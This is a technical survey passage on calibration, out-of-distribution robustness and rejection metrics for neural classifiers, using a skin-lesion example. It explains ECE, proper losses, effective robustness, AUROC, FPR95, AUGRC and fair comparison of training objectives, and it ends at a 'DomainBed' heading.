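# Calibration and out-of-distribution robustness of models trained with alternative objectives

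## Empirical risk minimisation and the ways training departs from it

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn by adjusting their parameters (the millions of numbers inside them) to reduce a quantity computed from example data, called the training objective. This objective is usually the average error over the training examples, and minimising it is then called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

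Researchers have proposed many other objectives, generally for one of three benefits: better accuracy on data that differ from the training data, confidence scores that match how often the model is right, or better rejection of inputs that belong to none of the classes. Judging these claims requires knowing what ERM does by itself and where it goes wrong.

### The default objective

Start with a loss function ℓ, which gives each prediction a penalty. What one would like to minimise is the expected risk, the average penalty over the whole distribution P from which inputs x and labels y come:

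$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody knows P. What one has is n labelled examples, so ERM averages over those:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation gives each training example the same weight, 1/n, regardless of which hospital or camera it came from. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) credits it to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. *Functional Risk Minimization* (Alet, Gehring and colleagues, 2024) remarks that the principle has stayed the same since the 1970s, while most of machine learning has changed.

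The empirical risk can be a poor substitute for the expected risk. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: a finite sample leaves large regions of the input space empty, some labels may be wrong, and the data the model receives in use may come from a distribution other than P. The empirical risk also depends on the model's loss at only n points, so a network with about as many parameters as examples can make it tiny by memorising them.

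For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. The network first outputs one raw score per class, the logits z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A three-class skin-lesion classifier might give a photo logits of 2 for melanoma, 1 for ordinary mole and 0 for basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer). Dividing the exponentials of the logits (7.39, 2.72 and 1) by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model therefore predicts melanoma with a confidence of 0.67. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class, so the loss is 0.41 if the lesion is a melanoma and 2.41 if it is a basal cell carcinoma.

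### Three kinds of test input

Once in use, this classifier may receive three kinds of input. New photos from the same clinics and equipment as the training photos are in-distribution data. If a clinic buys a new camera, the diseases stay the same but the colours and sharpness change, so its photos are shifted data. A picture of a dog is an anomalous input. None of the three diagnoses is right for it, but softmax still spreads a total probability of 1 over them.

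A melanoma classifier should still find melanomas in photos from a new camera, ideally with lower confidence if the change makes it less accurate. Given a photo of a dog, it should decline to answer. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changed conditions and new categories as separate axes. For a vision system trained without bicycles, a bicycle is a new category, while a night scene can contain familiar categories under conditions likely to make the system less accurate.

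The literature uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) both for images of new classes and for images of known classes that look different from the training data. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers agree that new classes count as OOD but don't agree about known classes that look different. Some benchmarks exclude these images, and others label them OOD. If a benchmark labels them OOD, a model scores higher for rejecting a good photo of a melanoma, a class it was trained on, because the camera is new.

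*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting anomalous inputs, defines a distribution as OOD if it puts its probability where the training distribution puts practically none. Taken literally, this could also cover images from the new camera if they are different enough. In practice, the benchmark uses the list of classes. A blurry dog is still a dog, so a dog classifier should accept it.

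*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses real dataset shifts, such as training on images from one mammography scanner and testing on images from others, or training on photographs and testing on clip art and sketches.

Both problems have affected skin classifiers outside the laboratory. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* reports that Model Dermatology, a public network covering 184 skin disorders, matched dermatologists on curated hospital images but did worse on two other collections. Image quality was the problem in photos from an internet forum, where the network's top prediction was right for 43.2% of adequate images and 32.9% of inadequate ones. In a telemedicine collection, the problem was disorders that the network had no class for.

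Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the new-camera experiment in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*. They trained a four-class model on dermoscopy images (magnified close-ups taken with a special lens) and tested it on smartphone photos. Macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts every class equally, fell from 74.27% to 54.92% on average over five training runs, and calibration got worse. The phone photos also differed in lighting, background and viewing distance, so the camera alone may not explain the drop.

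Skin lesions can also be anomalous inputs. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* describes a melanoma classifier that was tested on two kinds of keratosis absent from its training data. It was about as confident on them as on real melanomas.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

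Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of rain forecasts from 1920 that shows how to check it. On 15 occasions the forecast gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49%. It rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

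With three classes, a stricter version of calibration covers all the probabilities together. Among photos that get 70% melanoma, 10% mole and 20% carcinoma, the true diagnoses should occur in those proportions. Most papers check only the top class. A classifier can meet either version and still be useless to a doctor. For example, one that ignores the photo and always outputs the overall share of each diagnosis is perfectly calibrated.

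### Why cross-entropy ought to produce honest probabilities

There is a good argument that ERM with cross-entropy should produce calibrated models without any extra correction. Suppose that 70% of all lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas. A model that outputs 0.7 for them has an expected cross-entropy of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61. An output of 0.9 gives 0.76, and an output of 0.5 gives 0.69. The expected loss is lowest when the output equals the true frequency, and both overconfidence and underconfidence increase it.

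A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. In the notation of *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), ℓ(p, q) is the expected loss of predicting p when the true probabilities are q, so a proper loss satisfies ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for every p. The loss is strictly proper if only p = q reaches the minimum. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. A model that reaches the lowest possible expected value of either loss has therefore recovered the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) point out in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that a model can also be calibrated without recovering the true probabilities.

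Minimising a proper loss guarantees calibration if the model reaches the lowest possible expected loss, but real models come from a limited family, and the best member of that family may be miscalibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with two equally common classes and one input number x. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1; in class 1, between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, and the S-curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

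Błasiok and colleagues also show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no later adjustment of its output probabilities would lower its expected strictly proper loss. This is a much weaker condition than requiring the model to learn the true probabilities. A deep network can build simple adjustments of this sort into its own layers, so one might expect that after thorough training, a later correction would not lower the loss further.

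### Why large networks became overconfident anyway

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet, an old five-layer network, had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, and its confidence was well above its accuracy.

Their explanation starts with the fact that training can keep lowering the loss by raising confidence, even after the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. If the earlier photo with logits 2, 1 and 0 is a melanoma, doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the probability of melanoma from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. The training label assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class, which softmax cannot reach with finite logits, so raising confidence further would always reduce the loss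 a little more.

Wrong answers would normally stop this growth in confidence. Had the lesion been a basal cell carcinoma, the first doubling would have raised the loss from 2.41 to 4.14. But a network that has fitted its training labels makes almost no errors on the training set. Its errors occur on the test set, where its confidence is too high and training cannot correct it. Cross-entropy is still a proper scoring rule, but the network minimises it on the training examples, while calibration depends on the loss on new ones.

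Guo and colleagues found that late in training a ResNet on CIFAR-100, test cross-entropy got worse while test error kept improving, from 29% to 27%. They also found that ECE rose with depth and width, with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), though they did not claim that these factors caused the rise. On house-number photos, where a ResNet made only about 2% errors, its ECE was 0.44%, which fits the account because there were few test mistakes to be overconfident about.

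Later networks complicate this history. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models of the time, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters in a ResNet), were among the best calibrated. The reason is less clear. Błasiok and colleagues point to the amount of data, since lowering the training loss on a huge training set is nearly the same as lowering the test loss. Minderer and colleagues found that model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully account for the differences, and they attributed much of the variation to architecture. Newer designs are not always better calibrated, however. Chidambaram and Ge measured an ECE of 9.42% for a widely downloaded vision transformer on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where Guo and colleagues had measured 5.48% for a 152-layer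 ResNet.

### Calibration does not travel well

Everything so far concerns in-distribution data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model that is calibrated on such data stays calibrated when the data shift. For images, they applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For online advertising data, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries at random. The methods they compared included a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling (dividing the logits by one number fitted on undistorted held-out data), and an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

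| ECE on shifted data: median (upper quartile) | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 12.7% (28.8%) | 4.9% (18.0%) | 3.7% (11.0%) |
| ImageNet | 10.2% (16.4%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 3.2% (5.3%) |
| Criteo (advertisements) | 9.7% (13.5%) | 11.3% (14.9%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Temperature scaling still helped on images, but much of the calibration error returned as the distortions grew stronger. On the advertisements, it made results worse. Good calibration on in-distribution data usually did not lead to good calibration on shifted data, and for every method both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates declined as the shift grew. Under most of the methods, networks trained on handwritten digits also gave confident answers to images that were not digits. The ensembles did best on the images, but their members were trained in the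 ordinary way, so the gain did not come from a new objective. Minderer and colleagues later found that the decline under shift was less pronounced in newer architectures.

### Where an objective can depart from ERM

Hanselle and colleagues offer a compact way to see many of the alternatives as edits to one formula:

$$\min_{h}\ \Phi_{Q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(P_{\text{ref}})}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

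Here h is the model. One chooses a reference distribution P_ref, then a set U of distributions Q close to it, then a rule Φ for settling on a single loss, such as taking the worst case in the set. ERM is the case where the reference is the training sample and the set contains nothing else. The formula covers changes to labels, weights and inputs, but an objective can also differ in ways that lie outside it. The main points of departure are these:

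- The label: label smoothing moves a little probability from the annotated class to the others.
- The weighting of examples: group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on whichever predefined group of examples has the highest loss.
- The input: adversarial training alters each image slightly, in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the altered image.
- The extra data: outlier training adds images that belong to none of the classes and penalises confident answers on them.
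- The thing being modelled: a generative classifier learns how inputs and labels occur together, p(x, y), where an ordinary one learns only the probability of the label given the input, p(y | x).
- The source of feedback: reinforcement learning gives a reward for an answer that the model itself produced, in place of a loss against a fixed label.

One method can depart from empirical risk minimisation at several of these points. Mixup, for example, changes both the input and the label by blending two training images and their labels in the same proportion.

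## How to measure accuracy under shift, calibration and rejection

A comparison of training objectives needs to measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how accurate the model stays on shifted data, and how well it rejects inputs it cannot classify. Standard measures exist for all three, but each can improve without making the model more useful.

### Expected calibration error

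Let c be the model's confidence in its top class. The exact definition of ECE is

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(\text{correct}\mid c) - c\,\big|$$

At each level of confidence, one takes the difference between accuracy and confidence, ignores its sign, and averages over all predictions. No test set contains enough predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8137 to measure their accuracy, so most papers sort the n predictions into M bins of similar confidence, often 15, and compute

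$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It makes 600 of them with confidence 0.95 and gets 540 right, an accuracy of 0.90. It makes the other 400 with confidence 0.70 and gets 240 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. On average, the model's confidence is 7 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

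Besides this top-class version, some papers report classwise ECE, which computes a separate error for every class and averages them. On a toy set of 30 predictions, Silva Filho and colleagues get a top-class ECE of 0.21 and a classwise ECE of 0.18.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes two errors that binning introduces. Opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel inside a bin, and the averages in each bin are noisy. As an example of cancelling, suppose the 400 less confident predictions above were right 80% of the time instead of 60%. With two bins, the ECE is still 0.07. With one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.86, so the ECE drops to 0.01 even though the model is as miscalibrated as before.

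Noise has the opposite effect and raises the measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, all in one bin. It should get 80 right, but chance moves that number by about 4 in either direction, so the measured gap averages about 0.03. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in different bins don't cancel. With 15 bins like this one, a model whose true ECE is zero would score about 0.03. Narrower bins reduce the cancelling within each bin but increase the noise. A difference of one percentage point on a small test set may therefore be noise, and ECEs computed with different test set sizes or different bins aren't comparable.

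A better estimator can help, but only up to a point. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of a known impossibility result. For any estimator and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the estimator's average answer is far from the truth, because the true accuracy could fluctuate between neighbouring confidence values too quickly to detect from any finite sample.

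Their own measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It applies to predictions of a yes-or-no outcome and approximates a version of ECE that squares the gaps. It sorts the predictions by probability and computes each one's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. It then multiplies each residual by the next one, adds up the products and divides by n, the number of predictions. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. If it is overconfident in some range, the residuals there are negative on average, so the products of neighbouring residuals are positive on average. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap as the predicted probability goes from 0 to 1. For a smooth gap and a few thousand predictions, this shortfall is negligible.

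### Proper losses and the constant-confidence trick

Even an exact ECE would not be enough, because a model can reach zero while its confidence carries no information about individual inputs. The usual safeguard is to report a proper loss on the test data as well. The two common ones are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is cross-entropy averaged over the test set, and the Brier score:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

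Here p_ik is the probability that the model gives to class k for input i, and y_ik is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the skin-lesion photo, the model gives probabilities of 0.67 for melanoma, 0.24 for mole and 0.09 for basal cell carcinoma. If the lesion is a melanoma, the Brier score is 0.33² + 0.24² + 0.09² = 0.17. If it is a carcinoma, the score is 1.33. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.41 in the first case and 2.41 in the second. The Brier score cannot exceed 2 (or 1 in papers that halve it), while a single probability of zero on the true class makes the NLL infinite.

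Chidambaram and Ge show why the safeguard matters. They measured the accuracy of the vision transformer mentioned earlier on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images, then used that number as the confidence for every prediction it made on 40,000 other images. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, which left the predicted classes unchanged.

| Vision transformer on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | ECE × 100 | NLL × 100 | Brier × 100 |
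|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

The constant confidence easily beats temperature scaling when judged by accuracy and ECE together. It is useless in practice because it does not show which predictions to doubt, and the proper losses reveal this flaw. On the 85.14% of images that the model gets right, the NLL is −ln 0.8514 = 0.16. On the 14.86% that it gets wrong, the true class has a probability of only 0.1486/999, or about 0.00015, so the NLL is 8.81. The weighted average is 1.45, more than twice the unmodified model's 0.65.

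No one would publish this trick as a method, but a subtler one could have some of the same effect unnoticed. Chidambaram and Ge point out that an influential study of mixup's effect on calibration reported only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. They don't dispute such papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they advise always reporting a proper loss alongside ECE in new papers.

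### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper loss has a weakness of its own: it adds together two kinds of error with different remedies. Let C be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction f(X). In the notation of Berta and colleagues, every proper loss then splits as

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d_\ell(f(X),C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e_\ell(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

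where d(p, q) = ℓ(p, q) − ℓ(q, q) is the extra loss from predicting p when the truth is q, and e(q) = ℓ(q, q) is the loss that remains when the prediction is exactly right about the frequencies. Refinement error is large when the model gives the same prediction to inputs of different classes.

If we score only whether the top class was right, a right answer with confidence c gets a penalty of (1 − c)² and a wrong one gets c². The average penalty for the thousand predictions from before is 0.1555. Calibration error accounts for 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055 of it, and refinement error for the other 0.1500. Lowering the two confidences to 0.90 and 0.60 would remove the calibration error and leave the refinement error unchanged. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.78, the model's overall accuracy, would also remove the calibration error, but it would raise the refinement error to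 0.1716, more than the original total.

To measure the two parts on real data, Berta and colleagues use the fact that calibration error equals the largest reduction in loss that any relabelling of the model's outputs could achieve. Searching through all possible relabellings would overfit, so for neural networks they search only those that temperature scaling can produce:

$$p^{(T)} = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

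One picks the temperature T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, the lesion photo's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of melanoma falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

The drop in loss then estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error. For the vision transformer in the table, the calibration estimate is 0.6535 − 0.5683 = 0.085 and the refinement estimate is 0.568. The calibration estimate is probably too low, because a single temperature corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence but cannot fix, for example, a model that is overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. Any calibration error that remains is counted in the refinement estimate. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature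 scaling removes all the calibration error in one idealised case, with a linear model and two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed. They also use the loss after scaling to choose training checkpoints.

If a new objective's advantage in NLL over the baseline disappears after temperature scaling both models, fitting a single temperature after training would have achieved the same improvement. An advantage that remains means that the model trained with the new objective separates the classes better.

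The same idea leads to a better estimator of ordinary ECE. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a flexible recalibration model on part of the test data and applies it to the rest. For ECE on a yes-or-no outcome, the model only needs to classify each predicted probability as too high or too low. The estimate is the average of the residuals, with the sign flipped wherever the model's classification is "too high". For the thousand predictions, the correct classification is "too high" everywhere, which gives an average of 0.07, the true ECE. Misclassifications can only lower the estimate on average, so V-ECE tends to be too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high.

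One study tested estimators against a known calibration error by taking the predictions of real classifiers on 43 tabular datasets, fitting a model of how often each prediction was right, and drawing new labels from that model. With two classes, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the variants of V-ECE. With more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, though it typically recovered only about 72% of the true error. The case for replacing binned ECE is weaker with two classes, where binned ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin was statistically tied with the standard V-ECE, and older estimators were better at ranking models by calibration.

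### Accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts

Accuracy on a shifted test set is the obvious measure of performance under shift, but nearly anything that improves a model's accuracy on ordinary test data also improves it on shifted data. In an example from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly better on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

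Their remedy starts from a baseline. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 ImageNet models that had no special robustness training and fitted a line, after a logit transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the line fitted almost perfectly. It gives a function β, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above the line:

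$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. Then Model A's effective robustness is +7 points and Model B's is −4 points.

Effective robustness has the advantage of not increasing merely because a model was trained on more of the same data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that training on a random part of the same training set changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Larger models can also seem more robust only because their in-distribution accuracy is higher. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of shifts with graded strength, larger versions of a vision transformer did better on shifted images, but size had no benefit at equal in-distribution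 accuracy (the remaining correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.36).

A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on both standard and shifted data, if its standard accuracy falls a lot and its shifted accuracy falls a little. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. A useful intervention should score above zero on both measures.

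The definition of "effective robustness" also needs checking, because *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term for shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, with no baseline. By that definition, Model A scores 0.94 and Model B 0.84.

### When the trend reverses

Effective robustness only makes sense if standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this relation can turn negative, so that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst on shifted data. Wrong training labels can produce this reversal when combined with a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

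The first experiment used handwritten digits that networks had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits were coloured so that colour partly predicted the label, and this link was weaker in the shifted test set. Some of the training labels were deliberately made wrong, and the networks were trained until they fitted every label. Accuracy on the shifted test set rose with in-distribution accuracy when few labels were wrong, but fell as in-distribution accuracy rose when many were wrong.

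The second experiment used satellite images, with the region of the world as the spurious feature and a label-noise probability of 0.5. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks of different sizes and settings. The relation was negative among networks that fitted all the noisy labels. It was positive without label noise, so the spurious feature alone was not enough to reverse the trend. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fit every noisy label, whether because training stopped early or for other reasons.

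To memorise a wrong label, a network has to rely on irrelevant details of that one example, because the features that determine the class indicate a different answer. Each detail has little effect on ordinary test data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can have a large enough combined effect to flip the prediction. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the shift, the error grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. More data does not help, because at the same noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

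There can also be no trend in either direction. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data pooled from several sources, where the share of each label differs by source and changes once the model is in use. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group the model handles worst. The size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy under shift well, but in-distribution worst-group accuracy did not. This evidence is weaker because it comes from five training runs that differed only in their random seed and may be too similar to show a trend. Still, it is worth plotting the baseline models before using effective robustness on a new dataset. If they don't form a line, β has no meaning, and it is better to report in-distribution and shifted accuracy separately.

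### Rejecting anomalous inputs

To reject anomalous inputs, a detector gives each input a score that should be higher the less it looks like the known classes. One minus the model's confidence is the simplest choice. The usual summary is the AUROC, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes as

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

where S⁺ is the score of a random anomalous input and S⁻ that of a random in-distribution one. Say three anomalous inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and four ordinary ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Of the 12 possible pairs, the anomaly has the higher score in 11, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random scores give 0.5.

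A detector's usefulness depends on how common anomalies are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of the ordinary inputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 16%. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good when anomalies are rare, and recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) instead. Precision changes with the share of anomalies, so two AUPR figures are comparable only if that share is the same.

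A detector in use needs one threshold, and the usual measure at a single threshold is the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). Papers define FPR95 in two ways. Zhang and colleagues, in OpenOOD v1.5, count anomalies as the positive class. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, does the same. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and reports the share of anomalies accepted.

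FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether anomalies or ordinary inputs are treated as the positive class. A detector might give 90% of anomalies very high scores but score the other 10% just like ordinary inputs. To catch 95% of all anomalies, it must catch half of the difficult ones, which means also flagging half of the ordinary inputs, so its FPR95 is 50%. If it must instead accept 95% of ordinary inputs, it also accepts 95% of the difficult anomalies. These make up 9.5% of all anomalies, so its FPR95 is 9.5%. Its AUROC is 0.95 in both cases.

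Results also depend heavily on which anomalies the test contains. Near anomalies resemble the known classes, and far anomalies don't. For a melanoma classifier, a type of keratosis missing from the training data is a near anomaly and a dog is a far one. For models trained on CIFAR-10, OpenOOD v1.5 uses objects from other photo collections as near anomalies, and digits, textures and scenes as far ones. Similarity is harder to judge with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the anomaly datasets by how difficult existing detectors found them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near anomalies partly because of how the groups were chosen. Averaging over both groups can hide the fact that a detector works only on far anomalies.

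OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds shifted images of known classes to the inputs that the detector should accept. All the detectors in the benchmark performed much worse on this test than on the standard one. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar can do well on the standard test and still reject photos of known classes because they come from a new camera.

### Rejecting one's own mistakes

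A model may well misclassify a mole that closely resembles a melanoma, even though the mole is not anomalous. Selective classification aims to catch such cases by having the model answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold τ. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010.

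In the running example, answering every input gives a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.22. Answering only at confidence 0.95 reduces coverage to 0.6 and risk to 0.10. With the constant-confidence trick, every prediction has the same confidence, so the model must answer everything or nothing. Rejection depends on how confidence ranks the predictions, which ECE does not measure. Label smoothing, for instance, can make that ranking worse.

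Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to a model's few most confident mistakes. If one of the ten most confident predictions is wrong, the selective risk over those ten is 10%, however well the model ranks the rest. In a comparison of two methods on CIFAR-10, the one that was more accurate and better at ranking its mistakes below its correct answers still had the worse AURC, because of a handful of its 446 mistakes. Both methods made their most confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

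Their alternative divides the number of accepted mistakes by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the new curve (AUGRC) is the share of inputs that the model accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. It depends on only two things, accuracy and the ranking of mistakes:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

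AUROC_f is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with half credit for ties. For the thousand predictions, it is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.78, so the AUGRC is 0.074. If every prediction had the same confidence, AUROC_f would drop to 0.5 and the AUGRC would rise to 0.11. AUROC_f alone would be misleading because it ignores the number of mistakes. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

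Software can distort these curves too. The running example has only two confidence values, so its curve has only two real points. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found one implementation that treated tied predictions as if they had an order, which adds random noise. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, which favours models with many ties at the highest confidence. Neural networks often produce such ties because many of their confidences round to exactly 1.

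A score that is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs can still help a model avoid mistakes. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict properties of materials, tested whether detectors could recognise materials unlike the training data, and their average AUROC was close to chance. *MOOD* also measured how much the prediction error fell when the model abstained on the inputs with the highest scores, on a scale where 0 means no better than abstaining at random and 1 means abstaining on the largest errors first. Every detector in that analysis had a median above 0, and the weakest averaged 0.14.

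## How to compare training methods fairly

A paper that proposes a new training objective usually includes a table in which the objective beats ERM. The gain may come from the objective, but it may also come from a larger network, more tuning or use of the test data. A fair comparison changes only the objective, which takes six steps:

1. Fix the architecture, the starting weights, the training data and the augmentation (random changes to training images, such as crops and colour shifts). Otherwise a better network can pass for a better objective.
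2. Give every objective, including ERM, the same tuning budget. Tuning means trying out hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Someone who tries 50 settings for the new objective and one for ERM is partly measuring effort.
3. State which data decide the hyperparameters and the checkpoint (the saved copy of the network to keep). Two methods selected on different data are not comparable.
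4. Keep the shifted test sets and the anomalous test inputs out of every choice. Otherwise the result shows how well the authors fitted those particular tests.
5. Train several times with different random seeds, and check that the difference between methods exceeds what chance would produce.
6. Report results before and after the same post-hoc calibration. Otherwise the new objective may get credit for an improvement that ERM could have had from a single temperature.

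### DomainBed

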